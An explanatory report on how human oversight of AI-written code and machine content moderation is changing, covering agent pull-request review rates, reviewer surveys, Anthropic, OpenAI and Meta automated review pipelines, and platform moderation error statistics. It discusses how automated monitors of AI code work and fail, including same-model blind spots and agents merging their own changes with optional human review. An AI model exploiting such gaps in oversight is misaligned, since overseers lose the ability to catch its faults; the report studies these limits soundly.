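In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each. The low overall figure comes from the other repositories, where 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review and people took part in reviewing only 10%. The dataset has no human-written pull requests from those repositories for comparison, so we can't rule out that their owners review everything lightly. Some may work alone, with nobody to review their work.

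People did comment differently when they took part. Instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, made up 25.9% of human comments on agent-written pull requests, compared with only 1.6% on human-written ones. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully, or in reaction to an error message from an automated test. The remaining comments also include brief ones such as "LGTM" and "thanks", which Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate from technical criticism.

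Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. Under this rule, the human review rate at the company in He and colleagues' study would have fallen from 39% to 21%, instead of 89% to 68%. The rule misses any review where someone read the code and approved it without commenting, but counting every approval includes any given without reading the code.

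The changes that silent reviewers accept may show whether they are reading the code. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) compared the code before and after agent-written pull requests that drew no comments, looking for differences that might explain why developers accepted some and rejected others. According to Agarwal and colleagues, research on these silent merges has found no explanation in the quality of the code. This is consistent with people deciding without reading closely, but they may also have cared about something the quality measures left out, such as whether the project needed the change.

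It is also hard to tell which code an AI wrote. *On Autopilot?* (2026) separated changes that an AI agent submitted alone from those that a person and an AI tool produced together. The joint changes got much less attention, and 79.0% of those merged had no review or comment from anyone else. A study that includes only agents' own accounts will miss these changes. At a financial technology startup described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), agents prepared pull requests that appeared under human accounts, and the researchers had to ask the two engineers whether they knew when this had happened. Studies of public data can easily count such pull requests as human-written, which would make human and AI pull requests look more alike than they are.

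### What reviewers say they do

Most reviewers themselves say they are more suspicious of AI-written code than of human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. 64.9% rated their initial trust in AI-written changes lower, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them.

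Respondents also said they needed a different kind of evidence for AI-written code. Their most common reason for deciding that they had checked it enough was that they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves (55.2%), whereas for human-written code it was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). When part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to verify it, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change until the matter was resolved, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

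They said AI-written changes were harder to approve mainly because the AI lacked knowledge of the project. The code might work in isolation but ignore an earlier design decision or duplicate an existing component. Others mentioned code that looked right but contained subtle errors, or said there was no author who could explain why the code was written that way.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) uses the same survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In this paper, 77.8% of respondents said that the number of pull requests needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The gap between human-written and AI-written changes was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. For refactoring,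 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written change and 19.7% an AI-written one. Rahman and colleagues warn that the survey may exaggerate such gaps, because the question about AI-written code always came second and was worded slightly differently.

Some reviewers postpone or skip AI-written pull requests. When asked why, 64.9% chose a vague or generic AI-generated description, and about half chose a very large change that its author had not broken into parts.

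These answers are hard to reconcile with the growing number of silent approvals, but people may not do what they say in a survey. Only 239 developers gave usable answers, although the researchers had nearly 3,900 email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, so those who answered may care more about review than most. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, tested behaviour directly. In it, 385 developers were told that a proposed revision came from either a human or an AI, and were asked whether they would accept it. The label made no clear difference, but more complex code made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions, which suggests that they may have been least careful with the code that most needed checking.

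The survey is also a weak test of whether reviewers become less suspicious of AI-written code as they see more of it. The gap in trust was slightly smaller among those who had seen the most, but the correlation (−0.13) was so weak that it may be due to chance.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues measured coverage, or whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured depth, or how often reviewers approved and commented. Both studies could be right about a project that started reviewing every agent-written change while its reviewers became quicker to approve.

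The studies also cover different periods. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, when the increase in coverage that Agarwal and colleagues describe was just beginning. Developers may have merged the first agents' work casually and become stricter after bad experiences, or after their projects adopted rules for it. No one has yet published a matching analysis of individual reviewers in 2026.

He and colleagues' data run into 2026 and show review coverage falling at the company they studied. But that company had a target for merged pull requests and used automated reviewers on most changes. A volunteer who maintains a public project has no such target and may know little about the person submitting the code. Other companies therefore may not follow the public projects towards more review.

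Comparisons between AI-written and human-written code also depend on what researchers hold constant. Across the public projects, 50.2% of agent-written pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. But when He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones had slightly more comments. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. The reviewers could have been checking the AI-written code more closely, or it could have needed more correction.

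Even with perfectly consistent measurements, the same figure can have opposite causes. A review may be fast because the reviewer is skilled and knows the code, or because they skimmed it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tried to map the possible causes. They collected blog articles and online discussions in which developers wrote about code review, used AI models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 of these texts, and built a causal theory from the results by hand. The theory has 26 factors and 67 relationships, but most paths run through just two factors, review depth and reviewer skill. Skill here means how well a reviewer can use the attention they give to a change.

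According to the theory, AI tends to make code review shallower in several ways. Reviewers have more code to read, so they get tired and skim. AI-written code also tends to look tidy and conventional, which makes reviewers less careful. Suspicion can counteract this, but it slows the review. Agents' code is harder to review even for someone who tries, because often nobody had a clear intention for it, and the reviewer has to work out what it was supposed to do.

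How well people review code depends partly on how closely they have read earlier changes to it. A team that skims changes today will understand less of its code next year and review it less well. Developers who write less code may also become worse at judging it. But a reviewer who uses AI to clear away routine problems may have more time to study the design, and so learn more. In this theory, the effect of AI on review depends largely on the team's choices, such as which changes a person must read and how much of the work automated reviewers take over.

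Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as a set of hypotheses. It draws on texts by people who chose to write about code review, including companies that sell review tools, and some of the texts may be AI-generated. It describes what developers believe is happening, and they may be wrong about how much they skim or how much skill they have lost.

Approval rates and comment counts depend on how closely reviewers read, how skilled they are, and how good the code is. To separate these factors, future studies could plant errors in the code and record both how long reviewers read and what they find. Repeating this over several years would show whether reviewers' skill declines. Existing studies could easily have missed a decline, since even He and colleagues' records, the longest that follow the same developers, end ten months after the company set its target.

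## What have software companies put in place of the human code reviewer?

Some software companies no longer expect a colleague to read every change. They have tried at least four alternatives, which differ mainly in who can stop a faulty change before it merges.

| Arrangement | Example | Who examines a change | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added reviewer | Anthropic, March 2026 | AI agents, then a person | The person |
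| Review between agents | An OpenAI team, February 2026 | AI agents, and people if they choose to | The reviewing agents, or a person who looks |
| Risk tiering | Meta, May 2026 | Software for low-risk changes, people for the rest | Software, which passes doubtful changes to a person |
| Restored sign-off | Amazon, March 2026 (disputed) | A senior engineer | The senior engineer |

Almost all the published results come from the companies that built these systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI also sell theirs.

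### An extra reviewer at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began offering customers an automated reviewer in March 2026 after using it on its own code for months. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and review had become a bottleneck. When someone opens a pull request, a team of AI agents looks for bugs in parallel, checks the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. The agents post their findings as comments, and a person decides whether to approve the change.

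Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Its AI review agents found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. An average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25, about what 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time costs at $100 an hour.

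These figures show that more changes drew comments, but not how many faults still reached users. They also don't separate the agents' comments from those of human reviewers, who may now be writing fewer. The 1% figure may be too low, because an engineer who thinks a finding is wrong can ignore it. Still, the AI reviewer seems to catch problems that people would miss. In one case it flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed it.

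### From an extra reviewer to fewer human ones

By July, people had stopped reviewing some of Anthropic's code. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that each critical part of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has an owner who reviews every change to that part by hand. For changes to the "outer layers", Claude increasingly does the whole review. The team started with human review of everything and, over more than six months, dropped it for particular files once the automated reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there".

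That percentage can only include issues that somebody found. While people were still reading those files, their findings separately tested the automated reviewer. Once they stop, the team learns of a missed fault only if it causes trouble later, so the team relies more on the reviewer while having less evidence of how well it works. To compensate, the team adds the pull requests behind each incident to a set of test cases for future versions of the reviewer. This should prevent the same failure from recurring, but it protects less against new kinds of fault.

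In October, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) described the whole path of a code change. By then, Claude was writing about 90% of the product's code.

1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent, which starts without the first one's working context, reviews the change.
2. Once the pull request is open, automated tests run on several platforms. Any failure blocks the merge.
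3. Agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and requires approval from two people, one person or nobody. Changes to some files always need a person.
5. The tests run again on the latest version of the code with the change included.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the company then releases it gradually. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn a feature off or reverse the change.

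Now the automated reviewer can therefore stop a change, while many changes no longer need a second person's approval. Anthropic gives its customers a more cautious version, whose findings neither approve nor block a pull request, according to the product's documentation, *Code Review*. *AI in the PR review loop*, an Anthropic guide for customers, still leaves people to judge whether a change fulfills the intent of the plan and whether the risk is acceptable.

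The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. A change can therefore meet the goal even if nobody except the person who asked for it has looked at it. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the independence of the pull request's author was in doubt.

Wang reports that the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reversals would still have risen by 20%. Anthropic also released newer models during those months, so the code may have improved for reasons unrelated to review. Some faults don't lead to a reversal, as He and colleagues found at the company they studied, but the team also tracks incidents. It treats a rise in either rate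 as a sign that it has cut human review too far.

### When every reviewer is the same model

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) praised the process but objected that all its automated reviewers are Claude. If Claude has a blind spot, all the agents that vote on a finding share it. In paddo's coding experiments, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while a Google model passed them every time.

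To see what Claude missed as a reviewer, paddo looked at 51 cases in which a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of them the second model found at least one real bug, and in 29 it found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files.

These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 serious cases, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also judged which of the second model's findings were real, and rejected about a quarter of them. Most importantly, paddo didn't have Claude review the same changes a second time for comparison. Any second review might find something new, so it's impossible to tell from the logs how much of the benefit came from using a different model.

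Agents have also started to handle reviewers' objections. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reported in November that Anthropic had launched a set of agents to review pull requests. Osmani (2026) covers the matching Claude Code command in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, and explains that on Anthropic's own team, an agent commonly takes up a problem a reviewer has found and updates the pull request before the author returns. This spares the author an interruption, but the author may learn less about what was wrong.

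Two agents can also keep sending a change back and forth. According to paddo, one of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review in one night. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Merging changes without a second reader may also reduce a team's shared knowledge of its code. Wang counts maintaining that knowledge as one of the two jobs of review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of the product's code, though this was probably true of many large programs before AI.

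Anthropic has some evidence that people can be poor checkers too. Willison (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, whereas Anthropic's automated check would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The developers had no stake in the outcome, and approving a command in the middle of a task is different from reviewing a colleague's code. The comparison also leaves out how often the developers and the automated check would each block a harmless command. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human approval provides much protection.

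### False alarms and missed faults

An automated reviewer has to balance false warnings against missed faults. Its precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall is the share of real faults it warns about. Setting it to report more possible faults usually raises recall and lowers precision.

Suppose a batch of changes contains 50 faults. A cautious reviewer gives 30 warnings, of which 27 are correct, so its precision is 90% and its recall is 54%. A more sensitive reviewer gives 200 warnings, of which 45 are correct, so its precision is 22.5% and its recall is 90%. If developers have time to check 50 warnings and can't tell in advance which are correct, they will find all 27 faults flagged by the cautious reviewer, but only about 11 of the 45 flagged by the sensitive one.

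OpenAI chose the cautious kind when it trained a reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy tool, however good it is in theory. They wanted warnings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, a correct warning might save two hours of repairs, each warning might take ten minutes to check, and a false alarm might do further harm, in lost time and trust, equal to 20 minutes of work. In that case, a warning is worth giving if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If the fault would take 40 hours to repair, a chance of just over 1% is enough. A reviewer that leaves out doubtful warnings may therefore suit ordinary bugs but be wrong for rare ones that take much longer to repair.

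The best balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms also depends on who checks the warnings. When OpenAI trains models to write code, automated checks look for their mistakes and no developer has to read the results, so Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms in order to catch more errors. A company that removes the human reviewer should probably reconsider the balance too, because no person will read the code afterwards and catch the faults that the AI reviewer missed.

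Judging by OpenAI's figures, the trained reviewer seems useful. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The rate was 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on human-written ones. These rates are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. The reviewer found more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could see the whole repository and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines.

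In a test on known faults from OpenAI's own code, the reviewer also found a consistently smaller share of the faults in code written by Codex than in other code. That share also fell faster when Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computing power. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, but the faults in Codex's code could also be harder for any reviewer to spot.

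True recall may be lower than the test result. The known faults all came from comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and people had confirmed, so the test leaves out any fault that the earlier reviewer missed. The reviewer could also miss more faults in AI-written code than in other code. Trębacz and colleagues think it remains similarly effective there because it raises useful issues about as often, but that rate doesn't measure missed faults. They also warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

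### Optional human review at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team built a product without writing any code by hand. An engineer gives Codex a task, and Codex writes the code, reviews its own work and asks other agents to review it. Codex then responds to their comments and revises the change until all the reviewing agents are satisfied. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own.

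The team grew from three engineers to seven. In five months it merged about 1,500 pull requests and built up roughly a million lines of code, or about 670 lines per pull request. At the team's average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to check everything. Lopopolo estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken ten times as long.

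A reviewing agent can hold up a change by continuing to object, but the agent that wrote the change runs the process. Few other checks block a merge. The team relies heavily on fixed rules that software enforces, such as limits on which parts of the program may depend on which others. These rules apply to every change, however many there are, but they catch only problems that somebody has written a rule for.

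Lopopolo defends this approach by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can read. He adds that the approach would be irresponsible in a team with a low output. The harm a fault could do seems at least as important as the team's output. The product was an internal test version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, so a fault could do only limited damage. The argument would be much weaker for software that moves money or controls a medical device, where some mistakes are hard to undo.

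The approach also created work after the merge. Codex copied poor patterns that were already in the code, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down their principles and had agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo gives no fault or incident rates, and says the team doesn't yet know how well such a program's structure will hold up over several years.

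### Sorting changes by risk at Meta

At Meta, people still review the code changes that look risky, but software approves and merges many of the others. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Over the previous year, the number of changes per developer had risen by 51%, and the average change had roughly doubled in length. Reviewers were handling a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours.

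An AI-written change goes through these filters in order:

1. RADAR identifies where the change came from and accepts only approved automated sources. Many changes come from "runbooks", which are preset instructions for an AI agent to do one kind of task. A runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people must rarely have reversed or rejected its changes. It also has a daily limit.
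2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting controls, and code that requires additional review.
3. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Changes above the risk threshold go to a person.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person.
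5. If the change passes, it merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Automated rewrites that follow a fixed rule and involve no AI can skip the risk score and the AI review, because people have already approved the rule. Human-written changes go through similar filters. If a change passes, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, the author can skip the colleague's review too. The author can always wait for a human reviewer before merging.

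The risk threshold is a percentile, so at P20 only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk can pass. The default is P5 for human-written changes, P20 for most AI sources, and P50 for runbooks with a good record. Human-written code faces the strictest limit, perhaps because a runbook repeats one narrow task and builds up a record that Meta can check. Each part of the company can set its own limits, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

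According to Meta, its RADAR system had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. The approval rate reached about 60% after Meta relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues, also using Meta's figures, report that RADAR-reviewed changes were reversed at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

### Why the low incident rate doesn't prove that RADAR is safer

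RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so those changes should have fewer incidents whoever reviews them. This effect can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that low-risk changes contain 10 faults per 1,000 and other changes contain 100, and that people catch half of the faults in whatever they review while software catches only a fifth. If software reviews the low-risk changes and people review the rest, software misses 8 faults per 1,000 changes and people miss 50.

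| Type of change | Faults per 1,000 | Escape if software reviews | Escape if people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Other | 100 | 80 | 50 |

If a company has software review its low-risk changes and people review the rest, 8 faults will escape the software and 50 will escape the people. The software appears to be about six times safer, although people would have let through fewer faults in the same low-risk changes.

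Meta's risk model could produce a large gap in incident rates by itself. Adams and colleagues give an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then have six times the average incident rate and the rest less than half the average, a 13-fold difference even if the review itself stayed the same. RADAR's other filters should widen the gap further, so the 50-fold difference in incident rates is weak evidence of how well it reviews code.

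The rates are also harder to interpret because Meta divided reversals and incidents by all the changes that RADAR had reviewed, including some 200,000 that RADAR didn't merge. Some of these may never have been merged, and unmerged changes can't cause an incident.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that the comparison isn't causal. They report that relaxing the threshold was not associated with worse safety, but they give only one overall rate for each outcome, not separate rates for before and after the threshold was relaxed. The additional changes that the looser threshold let through could be noticeably riskier than the rest without moving the overall rate much.

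Incidents were rarer among RADAR-reviewed changes than among others, so the filters at least seem to be good at finding changes that need little attention. Safety could improve if reviewers spend the time they save on riskier code, even if software is a somewhat worse reviewer. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR-reviewed changes closed much sooner than human-reviewed ones, but not whether reviewers used the saved time this way.

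A fairer test would randomly send some of the changes that pass RADAR's filters to human reviewers. The test would need a great many changes because incidents among them are so rare, but RADAR has handled as many as 25,000 in a day. Meta has already run a similar experiment, a randomised test of extra reviewers.

### The dispute over Amazon

A company could also respond to AI-written code by requiring more human approval. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after several incidents, had begun requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes before release. Amazon denied introducing the requirement and said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

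The two accounts contradict each other about the rule, but their descriptions of the incidents may be compatible. If an engineer follows bad advice from an AI tool and types the faulty change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but not AI-written. AI tools could therefore have played some part even if Amazon's statement is true. Because the rule is in dispute, the case is poor evidence that companies are returning to human review.

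A rule like this would also be limited by the shortage of reviewing time that led other companies to automate. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened about 44 pull requests a month. A senior engineer who had to approve the work of four such developers would have about 176 to review. At 20 minutes each, that would take 59 hours, more than a third of a working month. Unless the company reduced the engineer's other work, the engineer would probably approve many of them quickly.

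## Who checks the decisions when platforms moderate by machine?

On the largest social platforms, software makes most removal decisions, usually before any person has seen the content. People still check these decisions, but mostly afterwards, and often only because a user has complained.

### A post's path from upload to appeal

Platforms differ in the details, but a post on a service such as Facebook or TikTok can pass through six stages.

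1. Software scans the post and estimates how likely it is to break a rule. Users can report the post later if the software lets it through.
2. If the software is confident that the post breaks a rule, it removes the post or limits its reach immediately.
3. Doubtful posts go into a queue, which software ranks so that moderators see the most urgent ones first.
4. A moderator decides what happens to the post.
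5. The platform re-examines a sample of past decisions to estimate how many were wrong.
6. The user can appeal to the platform and, in the European Union, take the dispute to an outside body.

Automatic removal gets harmful posts down sooner. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok took down 93.4% of flagged content within 24 hours of posting, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. But when the software removes a harmless post by mistake, a person now reviews it only after the removal, and only if the post lands in the quality sample or its owner notices and appeals. A comment on tomorrow's election will have lost most of its value by the time an appeal restores it.

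Software also keeps some harmless-looking posts away from reviewers. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quoted Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, as saying it used language models to screen out posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules. Meta said this let reviewers concentrate on likelier violations. If the model wrongly clears a post, the post stays up unless somebody reports it.

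Language models are taking over moderators' decisions too. By June 2026 they had replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and Meta aimed to have them handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The figures are from the Financial Times, as summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer new human decisions for training and testing later models.

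### What the platforms report about their errors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish figures on moderation twice a year. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review, according to Social Media Today. People therefore reviewed about 6 million of the removals.

Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that 93.8% of removals were automated in the second half of 2025, and that TikTok said 97.6% of the automated decisions had proved correct. TikTok removed 112 million items in those six months, so if the other 2.4% of automated decisions were all mistakes, the software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items.

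Comparisons with earlier reports are difficult. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. The next report's removal total was about four times as high, but it included comments for the first time, so the two totals aren't comparable. The accuracy figures may not be comparable either, because the earlier one covered TikTok's moderation systems in general and the later one covered only automated decisions.

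The error rate appears higher in TikTok's worldwide figures. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, after further review. Videos may be harder to judge than comments, and the EU may differ from the rest of the world. The reinstated videos include only the mistakes that TikTok found and corrected, so the true share of wrongly removed videos is probably higher than 4.8%.

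Meta prefers to report wrongful removals as a share of all content. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram. Only a small share of all content is removed, so this rate can be tiny even when a large share of removals are wrong. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, about one removal in ten was wrong. The number of wrongful removals is also large, since 0.1% of 200 billion posts would be 200 million.

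Automation can also produce many errors at once, because a bug can affect every post the system processes until someone notices it. A careless moderator can mishandle only the posts they have time to open. In late 2025, a bug caused Meta's false positives to more than double for a short time.

Platforms can miss harmful content as well as wrongly remove acceptable posts. Meta estimates how much harmful content gets through by sampling what people see and measuring prevalence, the share that breaks a rule. This estimate depends on who labels the sample. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the change to better reviewer training and a new review process.

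Meta now plans to use AI to measure the prevalence of violations as well. This could allow much larger samples, but if the AI that measures prevalence misses the same violations as the AI that removes posts, those violations won't appear in the statistics. People would have to keep labelling part of the sample to detect this.

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

In the first two years of the DSA, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The law doesn't let platforms decide these appeals by software alone, so people still have a role in them.

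The 30% figure is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people whose posts the platform wrongly removed are more likely to appeal than people who knew they were breaking a rule. Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts, and every appeal ends with the right answer. On both, 40% of the users with a wrongful removal appeal. The second platform makes twice as many mistakes, but a smaller share of its appeals could succeed because it has a simple appeal button that many rule-breakers also press.

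| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 500 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 200 | 400 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 190 | 1,800 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51% | 18% |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 5% | 10% |

Platform B looks better on appeals although its moderation is worse. In general,

share of appeals that succeed = e × a ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

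where e is the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongful removals that users appeal, and b the share of correct removals that they appeal. The platform can count successful appeals, but it needs a random sample of removals to estimate e. Even that sample won't show how many violations it has left up.

Reversals still give a minimum for the number of mistakes. If the platforms were right to reverse nearly 50 million decisions, they made at least that many mistakes. How much higher the true number is depends partly on how easy it is to appeal. *EU says Facebook and Instagram violate the Digital Services Act* (Çelebi, 2025) reports the Commission's preliminary finding in October 2025 that Meta puts "confusing" obstacles in the way of users who want to report illegal content or contest a decision. When human reviewers check removals mainly on appeal, a badly designed appeal form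 means they check fewer of them.

### Fewer moderators

In October 2024, TikTok had 6,354 human moderators covering the EU. Its August 2026 report listed 3,738, which was 41% fewer than in October 2024 but 64 more than in the previous report.

The cuts extend beyond the EU. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports layoffs in Singapore and, citing other media, in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. In August 2026, TikTok was preparing to close its Nashville office and cut 250 jobs, some of them in moderation, according to *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026). *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* (TRT Haber) reports that the company has described layoffs of hundreds of moderators as part of a move to AI moderation.

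AI doesn't fully explain the lower numbers in Europe. Israel (2026) writes in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that TikTok and Meta were cutting hundreds of jobs in Ireland and Spain while moving some of the work elsewhere. Moderators in other countries may still be making some of these decisions.

In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside contractors as AI systems consistently outperformed its existing methods (*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among the firms that have supplied moderators. Meta argued that AI suits repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals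 against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

In one early test, Meta's AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Later in the year, Meta reported that its AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations on average, so the early example was probably among the most favourable. Even if the software makes mistakes less often, the total number can rise if it handles many more posts than people did.

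Some of Meta's employees disagree with the company's account. The Financial Times's sources said the main motive was to help pay for Meta's investment in AI, which Meta denies. They also complained that the company was introducing the systems too quickly and without adequate measures of performance. In November, employees told the Guardian that layoffs had reduced moderation to "skeleton teams" and that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English (bdnews24.com, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). One said it had become "so much more difficult" to reach somebody who could correct a mistake (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). At TikTok, dismissed moderators are contesting the cuts (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

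Both sides could be right, because software that makes 13% fewer mistakes on average can still be much worse than people in a particular language. The difficult cases the employees see aren't typical, and Meta hasn't broken its average down by language. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase may reflect more takedowns, more people knowing where to report them, or both.

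### Whose edits get a second look

Human moderators have their own biases about whom to check. Volunteers who undo bad edits on Wikipedia tend to be more suspicious of people who edit without an account or have no profile page. In *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) studied what happened when software flagged particular edits for these volunteers.

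A machine-learning model scored how likely each edit was to be damaging, and the list of recent changes flagged edits that scored above certain thresholds. Edits just above a threshold are almost the same as those just below it, except that they are flagged. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared the two groups, a method called a regression discontinuity design. If volunteers undo noticeably more of the edits just above the threshold, the flag is the likely cause.

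Flags made volunteers more likely to undo an edit, especially if it came from an established editor, whose work usually attracts less suspicion. Once a volunteer had undone an edit, other people were less likely to restore it if it had been flagged. Flagging seems to have made moderation somewhat fairer by exposing bad edits from people whom volunteers would otherwise have trusted.

But the lower rate of restoration could mean either that the flags led volunteers to undo edits that really were bad, or that other people deferred to the flag, which would be automation bias. The comparison also holds the score constant, so it can't show whether the model gives some groups unfairly high scores. And the results come from a system in which software only flagged edits and a person decided whether to undo them, unlike the automatic removals on TikTok.

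### Checks outside the platform

As platforms have moved human judgement towards the end of the process, outside bodies have taken on more work. One is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions and policies. According to Meta, the Board agreed for the first time in late 2025 to examine how the company disables accounts. It also issued its first decision on AI-manipulated content under Meta's rules against fraud.

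Meta had answered 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025 and committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them. That figure includes recommendations Meta agreed only to explore, so it overstates how much the Board has changed.

The DSA also lets EU users take disputes to certified bodies outside the courts. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them within the centre's remit. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

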